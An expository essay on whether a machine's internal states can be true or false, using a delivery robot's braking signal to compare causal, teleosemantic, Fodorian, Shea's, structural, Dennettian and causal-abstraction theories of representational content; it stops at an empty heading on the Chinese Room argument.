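# Can a machine's picture of the world be true or false?

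## The question and the terms it needs

Robots and language models receive their input as numbers: brightness values from a camera, distances from a laser scanner, or the integers that stand for fragments of text, called tokens. A trained system builds internal states from those numbers, and researchers routinely call these states the system's representation, or model, of its surroundings. This description implies that the states can be right or wrong about something. Philosophers of mind were asking whether internal states can be either, and what would make them so, before computers existed. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have since encountered the same problem in their own work.

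A delivery robot driving along a pavement illustrates most of the difficulty. Its camera turns incoming light into a grid of brightness values, which a neural network transforms in stages. One of the resulting quantities, R, makes the robot brake whenever R exceeds a threshold. R exceeds the threshold when a child steps in front of the robot, but also when there is a cardboard cut-out of a child outside a toy shop, or a smear of grease on the lens while the pavement is empty. In which of these cases is R wrong, and who is entitled to say so?

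Whether R is right each time depends on what R is about. If R is about children, as many people would assume, it is right about the child and wrong the other two times. If R is about solid things in the robot's way, braking for the cut-out is no mistake, since the robot would have hit it. If R is only about shapes in the camera image, even the smear is no mistake, because the shape is in the image.

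| Possible content of R | Child | Cut-out | Smear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child is ahead | correct | wrong | wrong |
| A solid object is ahead | correct | correct | wrong |
| An upright dark shape is in the camera image | correct | correct | correct |

Nothing inside the robot differs from one row to the next. The number, the threshold and the brakes are the same.

### Content, and being wrong about something

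A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides what the system does about it. Its content is what it is about or represents as being the case. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls the physical state that carries the content the vehicle. R's vehicle is a number in the robot's memory, and its content is whichever row of the table is right, if any is. People easily confuse vehicle and content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word "feature" both for a component of the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. An engineer who points at R on a debugging screen and calls it "the child detector" also confuses the two, and assumes without argument that the first row is right.

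The accuracy condition of a representation is how the world must be for the representation to be correct. If R's content is that a child is ahead, the condition is that a child is ahead. A state misrepresents when it keeps its content but the world does not match that content. If R's content instead expanded to include whatever activated it, R would mean "child or cut-out or smear" and could never be wrong. Philosophers disagree about what fixes a state's content, but most agree that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent anything.

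The fact that the robot braked for nothing is not enough to show that R misrepresented the pavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* gives the example of someone who sees a car in a driveway and wrongly concludes that a neighbour is home. The conclusion is false, but the car is not inaccurate. Some philosophers treat perception the same way. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that sensations are raw feelings that do not represent the world, and that only the judgments accompanying them do. An engineer could likewise hold that the camera values, and perhaps R too, are just physical effects of light and grease, and that any error is in the later decision to brake.

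R might also be an order rather than a report. Martínez separates indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs the recipient to bring something about, and notes that some representations have both. If R's whole content were "brake", R could not be false, though it could be a bad order. The table applies only if R at least partly reports how things are.

### Truth and accuracy

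If R's content is that a child is ahead, R is either true or false, like a sentence, and philosophers call the accuracy condition of such a state its truth condition. But the robot probably also keeps something more like a map, such as a grid of the pavement in which each cell holds an estimate of whether anything occupies it. Such a map could show the kerb in the right place, a lamp post half a metre too far to the left, and a bench that the council took away last week. It would be odd to call the whole map false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* similarly uses "true" for the belief that Elvis is dead and "accurate" for a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red.

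Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, explains degrees of accuracy by splitting a state into separate contents. Suppose an experience presents a red cube straight ahead and a blue ball to the left. If both are there but the ball is black, the experience is accurate about the ball's location and inaccurate about its colour, so it is partly accurate but inaccurate overall. This also works for the robot's map, but an engineer cares about more than the number of errors. A lamp post ten metres out of place and one half a metre out of place each count as one error, so distinguishing them requires measuring the size of the error too.

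Siegel takes accuracy to be freedom from error, so on this view leaving something out is not by itself a mistake. Whether an omission makes the robot's map inaccurate then depends largely on how its software treats an empty cell. If an empty cell means "no information", the map can leave out a litter bin without being inaccurate, but if the route planner treats empty cells as clear ground, the same map misrepresents the spot where the bin stands.

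It is harder to say whether a confidence score is true or false. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) reports that VGG19, an image-recognition network from 2014, assigned a photograph of his cat in a hat a 19% probability of "Siamese cat" and 10% of "bath towel". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers of perception think that experiences that reflect uncertainty have no accuracy conditions, because no single way the world could be would make them correct. One can still check, over thousands of photographs, whether things given a 19% probability are present about 19% of the time, but this tests the estimates as a group and doesn't show whether the estimate for the cat photograph was correct.

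Accuracy is always relative to some situation, and for R the natural one is the stretch of pavement in front of the camera at that moment. R can therefore be accurate by luck. Suppose the smear switches R on while a child happens to be standing behind it, completely hidden from the lens. If R's content is that a child is ahead, R is correct, although the child had no part in producing it. Siegel describes the human counterpart, a hallucination that happens to match the scene before the person's eyes exactly. She counts it as accurate but denies that the person perceives anything in the scene.

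### Whose aboutness is it?

Intentionality is the technical name for being about something, and has nothing special to do with acting on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. They also explain why this relation is strange. Someone can sit next to a thing only if it exists, yet people have had beliefs about Poseidon. The description of the object also matters. A person can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. So "a child is ahead" and "a solid object is ahead" are different contents for R to have, even if every child on the pavement is also a solid object.

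Suppose a person reads a thermometer and comes to believe that it is 20 degrees outside. The belief seems to be about the temperature in its own right. The height of the liquid is about the temperature only because people made the instrument, painted a scale on it and use it to measure temperature. If someone painted a different scale on the glass, the same height would mean something else, even though the liquid hadn't changed. Philosophers say that the belief has original intentionality and that the thermometer has derived intentionality, which comes from its makers and users.

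Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the idea with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state. A worthless metal slug occasionally does the same, and everyone counts that as an error. Then somebody ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines could not distinguish Panama's quarter-balboa coins, at least those minted from 1966 to 1984, from American quarters. The mechanism works as before, but now quarter-balboas are the correct coins and American quarters count as slugs. Only the intentions of the designers, owners and users determine which of the machine's responses are mistakes.

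On this pattern, whoever runs the robot decides whether R is wrong. If the robot were sold to a warehouse that has no children in it and wants it to stop for pallets, different things would count as errors. Training complicates this a little, because nobody set R by hand. Poldrack argues that an image network definitely makes an error when it labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for a person to see, because researchers know they trained the network to classify objects with as few mistakes as possible. But people chose that objective, so anyone who thinks the drinks machine's errors count as errors only because of its owners' purposes can say the same about the gibbon label and the researchers' purposes.

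R differs from the thermometer in at least one way. It has a reader inside the robot, the braking system, which responds to it whether or not a person is watching. The thermometer has no internal reader, and neither do the tree rings in Martínez's example. An onlooker can learn a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them. Philosophers disagree about whether an internal reader is enough for original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland describe the view that every artifact has only derived intentionality as a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". They think it is more promising to deny that human mental states have any special, underived aboutness. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle hold instead that original intentionality exists and that the drinks machine's states do not really mean anything.

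### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about whether a machine "really knows" what is in front of it often slide between four questions:

- Does R have content at all?
- Is its content accurate?
- Can the robot find out whether it is accurate?
- Does the robot understand or experience anything?

Saying that R has content leaves its accuracy entirely open, because a false state has content just as much as a true one does. It may even leave open what the content is. In frogs, researchers established decades ago that a particular brain region responds to small moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey, yet, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note, the format and content of the representations involved are still under debate. (Frogs reportedly go for cardboard cut-outs too, provided these have a worm's general shape and movement, which suggests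 that the snap relies only on features that worms and cut-outs share.)

R's accuracy does not depend on whether the robot can check it. When there is a smear on the lens, R is correct if a child is hidden behind it and wrong if not, although the camera values are the same in both cases. The robot could catch some errors. If it rolls forward, the smear stays on the same pixels while the rest of the scene moves, and a program can test for that. Detecting the cut-out would take a different test, perhaps a laser scan to show how flat it is. A robot without either test brakes in the same circumstances as before, and lacking the tests does not change how accurate its R is.

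Passing such tests also would not show that the robot understands what a child is, or that it has any experience. The test for the smear is one more computation on pixel values. In people, too, content seems able to occur without experience. Cognitive scientists attribute content to processing in the early visual cortex, at a level below anything the person thinks. Reid's view implies that each can occur without the other, since he held that someone could in principle make the same judgments without the sensations, or have the sensations without the judgments. Searle's Chinese Room argument is about understanding, and someone who fully accepts its conclusion could still ask whether the brakes come on for the right things.

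### One word in several fields

Some of the confusion comes from the word "representation". Philosophers tend to reserve it for states that have content and can be wrong. Neuroscientists, according to Fallon, Ryan and colleagues in The Transmitter's *What are we talking about*, use it more casually, to mean that information relevant to behaviour can be detected in neurons or groups of neurons. In computer science the word long meant the format of stored information, such as binary 1000 for the number 8. In machine learning it now usually means the internal encoding a network computes from its input.

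Baker and colleagues sort these habits into three levels, and R could qualify at any of them. At the lowest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. R depends statistically on children, cut-outs and smears, so it represents all of them, just as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The middle level requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that other parts of the system could use. Researchers often test for this with a probe, a small model trained to read a given property from a network's internal activity. The top level requires that the system actually use the state. Researchers can test this by forcing R on in front of an empty pavement and seeing whether the robot brakes. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research, but they are clear that the lowest one has no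 room for misrepresentation. In their example, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image reaches to the wrong side of everything, yet their visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

It is easy to report evidence for one level as if it were evidence for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it. A probe may find "child" in the robot's network even if that information has no effect on the brakes.

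Scientists seem unsure when a brain response counts as a representation. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. An overwhelming majority agreed that cognition involves representations. But when the neuroscientists and psychologists read about a brain response to a picture and were asked whether it represented what was in the picture, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". In one scenario, similar to the case of the cut-out, a brain area that responds to faces responds once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were generally unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, and philosophers were less unwilling. The differences between disciplines were small overall, which is some evidence against the idea that each has its own settled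 meaning of "representation", though the survey did not cover computer scientists.

Favela and Machery took the results as a sign that the concept is imprecise and may need to be reformed or even eliminated. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) objected that this conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. The scenarios were also short, and a respondent might reasonably attribute a single stray response to noise. Favela and Machery have since taken a more relaxed view. According to the host of a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), they argued in a later piece that it may be fine for people to use the term in slightly different ways, and that this may even help researchers in different fields communicate.

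Loose usage does little harm when engineers are only comparing encodings. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think it causes trouble when people treat a result about encodings as a claim about reality. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks are converging on the structure of the world itself. The evidence for it is that larger networks increasingly agree on which inputs resemble which. Two delivery robots from different makers could agree perfectly on this, each grouping the child with the cut-out and the smear, and we still couldn't tell from their agreement which row of the table describes them. Landau and Keren argue that we would need an account of what determines a state's content.

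## What makes an internal state capable of being wrong

Since the late 1970s, philosophers have proposed accounts of what determines a state's content. Each account is a rule that derives what a state is about from facts about the system, such as what activates the state or how it came to exist. Most of these philosophers want those facts to exclude anyone's meanings or intentions. They would reject "R is about children because the engineers meant it to be" because it explains what R is about by relying on what the engineers' intentions are about.

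Some of the rules depend on a system's past, so the delivery robot needs one. Suppose its engineers trained it on real pavements, where children sometimes stepped out in front of it. The robot lost points for every collision, whatever it hit, and a few points for every stop with nothing in the way. During this training, R formed inside the network and came to control the brakes. The robot never encountered cut-outs or had a dirty lens. Then the engineers froze the network's settings and sent the robot out past the toy shop.

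### Whatever switches the state on

The simplest rule, that a state represents whatever causes it, has some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts that Dennis Stampe asked in 1977 what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance can't be the answer. It seems to be a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

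Applied to R, however, the rule makes error impossible:

1. R represents whatever causes R.
2. Children cause R, so R represents children.
3. The cut-out outside the toy shop also causes R, so by the same rule R represents cut-outs.
4. R's content is therefore "a child or a cut-out is ahead".
5. When the robot stands in front of the cut-out, that content is true.

The smear also becomes part of R's content, as does anything else that ever sets R off, because each apparent mistake just adds an item to the list. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a disjunction, a string of alternatives joined by "or".

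The rule also doesn't specify how far back along the causal chain to look. The child causes R, but so do the light from the child, the pixel values and the activity in the network's earlier layers. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

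One way out is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, with a clean lens and good light. This excludes the smear, but not the cut-out, which looks like a child even in those conditions, or the pixel values, which cause R in all conditions. Fodor also asked why R, if it means "child" when the lens is clean, should still mean "child" rather than "child or smear" when the lens is dirty. One could answer that the clean lens shows what R is *supposed* to do, but that answer relies on a claim about R's function.

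### A function to indicate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication, in which R indicates C if the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is one. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that a person is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels ring them, a ringing bell no longer indicates that a person is there.

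Indication can't be false, since a doorbell that rings when nobody is there isn't indicating a visitor. But a thing can fail to perform its function. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it acquires this function when evolution or learning gives it a role in controlling movement because of what it indicates.

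During the robot's training, R came on only when a child was in front of it, and every child was also a solid object. Training kept R connected to the brakes because this prevented collisions, so R's function seems to be to indicate something solid ahead. R fails at this when the smear sets it off, so it is wrong. It is right about the cut-out, which is solid enough to hit.

Fodor objected that a training period can't keep later errors out of the content. In *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, Cash illustrates the argument with Diedre, who learns to recognise kangaroos and later mistakes a wallaby for one. If a wallaby can trigger her kangaroo state now, one would have triggered it during training had it come along. So training never tied the state to kangaroos alone, and the state means "kangaroo or wallaby" and is correct. Likewise, a smear of grease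 on the lens would have switched R on during training. Kim Sterelny thought this objection set too high a standard, because any physical device can be made to fail by something. His reply has some force in R's case, because R was connected to the brakes as a result of the children who actually turned up, and smears that only might have turned up had no effect.

Cash draws a different lesson, which applies well to trained networks. If Diedre had seen only kangaroos and walruses, her state would separate animals that hop on their back legs from animals that don't, and "hops on its back legs" would describe its content better than "kangaroo" or any list of species. Similarly, a network trained on children and empty pavements, but on nothing else with a child's outline, has had no need to learn what distinguishes a child.

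Dretske worried that a state's function can be described in more than one way, which leaves it unclear whether the state is wrong. His example was ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free surroundings and contain tiny magnets, which steer them down into the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up to their deaths. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, R's function could be to indicate a solid object or to indicate a certain shape in the camera image, and on the second description the smear is not an error.

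Dretske's answer was that content becomes definite in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If the robot could learn to switch R on in response to a laser scan, a nudge on the bumper or a shout of "stop", no fixed list of sensor patterns would cover what R responds to, and the solid object would be what all the cases had in common. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. The delivery robot's list was complete when the engineers froze its settings. Dretske later stopped requiring this kind of learning for content in general, which leaves open how to judge the smear case.

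### Errors that depend on correct uses

Fodor's own theory does without history. He started from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses, while correct uses don't depend on mistakes. A fox at dusk sets off someone's "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would set it off even if foxes never had. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a state means X if it meets three conditions:

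- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at the present moment and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did earlier, yet nobody thinks their salivation means "food".

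We can apply this to R by imagining one causal connection cut at a time. If children no longer switched R on, the cut-out wouldn't either, as Fodor requires. But because the two look alike to the camera, any change that stopped R from responding to the cut-out would also stop it from responding to children. Each connection depends on the other, so R can't mean "child". The encyclopedia describes the same problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade".

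The shape in the camera image fits Fodor's conditions better. If every child in town wore an enormous round costume, children would no longer switch R on, but an upright dark shape in the image still would. If R stopped responding to the shape, children would no longer switch it on either. The link between children and R therefore depends on the link between the shape and R, and not the other way round. So for a robot with one camera, Fodor's conditions give R the content "an upright dark shape is in the camera image", and R is right all three times.

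Adding sensors would change this result without obviously improving it. Each sensor would keep working if another failed, so there might be no single connection on which all the others depended. An engineer can also switch R on by typing a number into the robot's memory, just as a surgeon could set off a brain state with an electrode. The connection between the typing and R doesn't depend on children or shapes, so strictly speaking R fails the second condition and means nothing.

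Critics also ask why the dependence should hold. The natural answer is that people react to the fox because they take it for a dog, but the theory was supposed to explain what it is to take one thing for another.

### What the state has done for its users

Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use a state, which she calls its consumers. In one of her examples, a beaver splashes its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving at a splash helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. More generally, a state's content is what had to be true of the world for a consumer's response to do some good on the past occasions when it did. This branch of philosophy, which derives content from what selection favoured, is called teleosemantics.

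R's consumer is the braking system. Braking saved the robot points when something solid was in front of it, so R means that something solid is ahead, and only the smear makes it wrong. Millikan's rule doesn't require R to have been reliable, even during training. A nervous beaver may splash at nothing most of the time, but the splash still means danger if the few real alarms kept the habit going. Likewise, R could have stopped the robot for nothing nine times out of ten, provided the tenth stop saved enough points.

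Philosophers have tested the theory mostly on frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that someone flicks past them. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means "frog food" because snapping fed its ancestors only when food was in front of them, so the state is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Fodor replied that flies and small, dark, moving things went together where frogs evolved, so a mechanism for catching one was also a mechanism for catching the other. If the state's content depends on which description a biologist chooses, it isn't a fact about the frog.

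The standard answer to Fodor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that selection is causal. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. This rules out effects that merely accompany the useful one. It helps less with the frog, because ancestral frogs got their food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the look of the prey and its nutritional value contributed to their survival.

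Karen Neander determines what a state represents by looking at how it is produced. A frog's visual system has never been able to detect nutrients, so evolution can't have favoured it for responding to them. Evolution can have favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her account that is what the frog's visual state represents, and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no visual mistake. A frog with damage to its thalamus does make one when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander adds that the frog responds to the pattern on its retina as a means of responding to the object outside, and never the reverse, so the state represents the object rather than the pattern.

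For R, Neander's rule gives something like "an upright, child-sized figure is ahead". As on Millikan's theory, responding to the cut-out is correct and responding to the smear is an error, but the two theories would disagree about a mannequin made of smoke. Neander's choice suits a scientist studying how the visual system works, while Millikan's suits one studying why the creature kept behaving that way. David Papineau thinks the content may be indeterminate in creatures without distinct beliefs and desires.

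Millikan's rule can also assign contents that the creature would never recognise. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind animals in which a mutation produces an inner state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise and thus escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state spread because of this protection, so by Millikan's rule it represents snorf-free space. Yet the kimu would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks it absurd to say that they had been representing the absence of snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that a state can represent a different property from the one that causes it. A trained network could be in the same position whenever engineers reward it for something it cannot sense.

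### Swampman

Theories that rely on history face a counterexample. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that assembles a particle-for-particle duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and talks philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so Millikan's and Neander's theories imply that nothing in him has a function and that his apparent beliefs are neither true nor false, which many people find incredible.

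Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to produce a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. He argues that the gauge isn't broken, though people are tempted to call it that, because nobody designed it to do anything and so there is nothing it fails to do. Perhaps, he suggests, people should correct their intuitions about Swampman in the same way.

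Millikan replies that the members of a real scientific kind are alike for a reason, which is why studying some of them tells us about the others. People and birds that represent things share a history of selection, whereas Swampman resembles them by coincidence, so he isn't a member of *Homo sapiens* or a test case for representation.

*What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, accepts this reply but defends another use of Swampman. If an animal performs a task as well as before after neuroscientists remove a brain area, they infer that intact animals don't need that area for the task. This inference doesn't require the damaged animal to be a normal member of its species. Philosophers can similarly imagine removing selection history and ask whether explanations in cognitive science work as well without it. If they do, history wasn't contributing to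 them. This argument is harder to dismiss than the original counterexample, though a defender of history could answer that content also explains why past behaviour succeeded, and a newly formed Swampman has no past behaviour to explain.

If the manufacturer copies R's network into a thousand new robots, the copies are not Swampmen, because their settings come from the original training. Swampman matches Davidson only by coincidence. A robot would be comparable to Swampman if a random number generator happened to produce the same millions of settings. For real networks, the more pressing question is whether training is the right kind of history.

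### Functions from learning and design

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives an account on which an internal state can be wrong. He points out that scientists often know what a system responds to and how it behaves, but still disagree about what it represents. For example, psychologists argue over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour.

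His account starts with task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces robustly across a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised because of their effects. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the way a behaviour helps an individual organism survive. In artifacts, intentional design can also supply the function. A state then represents the thing or condition whose relation to it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

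The robot's task function is to stop before it hits something. It does so at different speeds and in different light, and the penalties in training stabilised this behaviour. R correlates with both solid objects and shapes in the camera image, but its correlation with solid objects explains the robot's success more directly. The shapes help only because solid objects usually produce them. R therefore represents a solid object ahead, and the smear is the only case in which R is wrong.

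Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at the moment he is created. Landau and Keren, who apply Shea's view to machine learning, note that these states can acquire content once Swampman starts to interact with his surroundings and gets feedback. They conclude that the lack of an evolutionary past need not stop language models from representing things. This leaves open what function their training gives them, and it is not obvious that the function of a model trained only on text involves anything beyond the text.

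On a theory like Shea's, the content of R depends on the scoring. Suppose a second team had penalised collisions only with children, counted every other stop as needless, and happened to get an identical network. In that team's robot, R would mean "child", and braking for the cut-out would be an error. The second robot would therefore make mistakes that the first didn't, even though the two would behave identically on every street.

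A critic could call R's intentionality derived, as with the drinks machine in Panama. Fodor made a similar complaint about Dretske's training period, that we may say a pupil learned "dog" and not "fox or dog" because the teacher had dogs in mind. This objection can be partly answered. Once the scoring is in place, it is a fact about the training run which stops helped the score and which hurt it, whatever the engineers had in mind. If they meant to penalise collisions with children but their software counted every collision, the training favoured braking for solid objects. When the function comes from design instead, it does depend on the designer's intentions, and Shea's account then explains only derived content.

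### Maps and matching structure

The theories so far suit a state like R, which is either above its threshold or not. Under another rule, which suits the robot's map of the pavement, a set of internal states represents a set of things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things. Neighbouring cells in the map correspond to neighbouring patches of pavement, and the map is wrong where the relations don't match, for example where it puts the lamp post on the wrong side of the kerb.

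Matching structure is easy to find, however. Given enough states and a free choice of what each one stands for, one can match almost anything to almost anything else. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928. A statistical version of this problem arises with neural networks. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the number of accidental matches grows as models get larger. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the similarities that earlier researchers had reported between networks disappeared.

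Shea and others therefore require that the system use the correspondence. In the rat hippocampus, each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular location, and the links between the cells match the layout of the locations. On Shea's view, the links represent that layout because the rat's brain uses them to work out routes.

Suppose R rose steadily as an obstacle came nearer. The order of its values would then correspond to the order of the distances. But the brakes respond only to whether R is above the threshold, so they don't use this correspondence, and R doesn't represent distance. R would represent distance if the engineers changed the brakes to press harder at higher values. On this theory, R as currently used has too little structure to represent anything by itself, although it could have content as one cell of a map, where "on" means that the space ahead is occupied.

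Structure alone also doesn't determine which part of the world a map is supposed to fit. If the robot loads its map of Mill Lane while driving down Station Road, it makes an error even though the map matches Mill Lane perfectly. Robert Cummins distinguishes a representation's content from its target, the thing it is meant to represent on a given occasion, and counts a mismatch between the two as error. The target depends on what the system is using the map for, so explaining error in terms of structure still requires functions.

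Williams and colleagues note that philosophers have begun to apply structural theories to language models.

### Dennett's thermostat

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On this view, the system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it, so Dennett doesn't look for a hidden fact that fixes a state's content.

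His simplest case is a thermostat, which one could say believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other inputs and outputs, so nothing about its inner workings is specific to temperature.

Dennett then imagines giving the device more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing a fuel and buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and fewer interpretations of its states make sense of everything it does. Eventually only one interpretation may be left in practice, although Dennett thinks others always remain possible in principle.

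With one camera and a brake, the robot is much like the plain thermostat. On most days, we could predict its behaviour about equally well by taking R to mean "a child is ahead", "something solid is ahead" or "time to stop", and Dennett would see no point in asking which one R really means. Suppose the robot could also listen for voices, slow down near schools at going-home time, steer around bins but wait for children, and call for help if a child fell over. Taking R to mean "a child is ahead" would then explain much that "something solid is ahead" didn't, and braking for the cut-out would look like a mistake in light of the robot's other behaviour.

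Dennett's view explains why adding a sensor seems to make what R is about more definite, even if R stays the same. It also implies that very simple systems have no determinate errors, which is a problem for anyone who wants content to be independent of interpreters. This doesn't trouble Dennett, who also regards the frog's indeterminacy as harmless.

### Finding the conditions in a network

Researchers can inspect and change any number in an artificial network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this access to turn the philosophers' conditions into tests. Following earlier work by Harding, they say that a state represents a property in some task only if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent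 the property.

The main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of pictures, say two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A simple procedure solves it. One variable, B1, records whether the shapes match, another, B2, records whether the faces match, and the answer is yes if B1 and B2 agree. Suppose both faces are smiling and a researcher sets B2 to "different". The answer changes, which shows that the procedure uses B2, and B2 is now wrong about the faces.

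A network contains no labelled variable B2, so Geiger and colleagues need a way of saying that it follows the procedure anyway. They use causal abstraction, a mathematical test of whether a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simple procedure, τ translates states of the network into states of the procedure, and ω does the same for changes. The equation holds if forcing a change on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the procedure and running that.

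In a small network that they built by hand, one unit outputs x₃ − x₄ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for x₄ − x₃. The two outputs are equal exactly when x₃ and x₄ match, so the pair of units together corresponds to B2. Units in trained networks rarely match variables this neatly. In one network trained on the puzzle, Geiger's team found no group of units that corresponded to the variables until they rotated the coordinates they used to describe the network's activity.

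The disjunction problem returns here. Suppose the trained network follows the procedure almost perfectly, but treats one mismatched pair as a match. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair. But a slightly different procedure that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and by that procedure the network makes no mistake. Similarly, the variable that fits R perfectly is "child or cut-out or smear". Geiger and colleagues recognise that error is possible only if researchers are allowed to prefer a description that fits less well.

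Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the allowed translations, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Someone determined to find a "child ahead" variable could therefore find one almost anywhere.

Geiger and colleagues suggest judging descriptions by how well they predict new cases. If a child who solves the puzzle with faces represents sameness in general, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. If she fails with the arrows, she probably represented something narrower.

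This is of limited help with R, because the best description depends on what we want to predict. The description that best predicts R's response to a shop-window mannequin or a film poster is "an upright dark shape is in the camera image", and by that description R is not wrong in any of the three cases. If the engineers want to predict what further training under the old penalties would do to R, "something solid is ahead" is better, because stopping for smears loses points and training would tend to eliminate it. Geiger and colleagues mention Cameron Buckner's related idea that a system can count as falling short of a procedure if it treats its failures as errors and tends to correct them, but the frozen robot has no such tendency.

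Other researchers have focused on how a system uses its internal states. Several teams have trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activity, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. As Williams and colleagues recount, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that information is a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour as a belief with that content would. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the relevant activity to test whether it affected the output. R easily passes this kind of test.

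Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a higher standard for the kind of representation that can support inference. The system's own organisation must treat a mismatch as a failure, and it is not enough that an outside observer can see one. R falls short because nothing in the robot responds differently to a correct stop and a mistaken one. The standard would rule out many of the states in this debate, very possibly including the frog's. Wu also argues that the main theories presuppose a system that already represents things, and so can't explain how representation begins.

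None of the theories implies that the internal state of the robot as described, with one camera, penalties for every kind of collision and frozen settings, means specifically "a child is ahead". For any of them to imply this, the engineers would have to change the robot's training, sensors or abilities.

| Theory | What R represents | Child | Cut-out | Smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Anything that switches R on | correct | correct | correct |
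| Dretske: function to indicate | A solid object ahead or a shape in the image, with nothing to decide between them | correct | correct | unsettled |
| Fodor: asymmetric dependence | A shape in the camera image | correct | correct | correct |
| Millikan: what made the state useful | A solid object ahead | correct | correct | wrong |
| Neander: what the system was selected to respond to | An upright, child-sized figure ahead | correct | correct | wrong |
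| Shea: task functions | A solid object ahead | correct | correct | wrong |
| Structural correspondence in use | Nothing alone; within a map, that the space ahead is occupied | correct within a map | correct within a map | wrong within a map |
| Dennett: best interpretation | No single answer for so simple a robot | correct | unsettled | unsettled |
| Causal abstraction | Depends on what researchers want to predict | correct | unsettled | unsettled |

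## The Chinese Room argument and its replies

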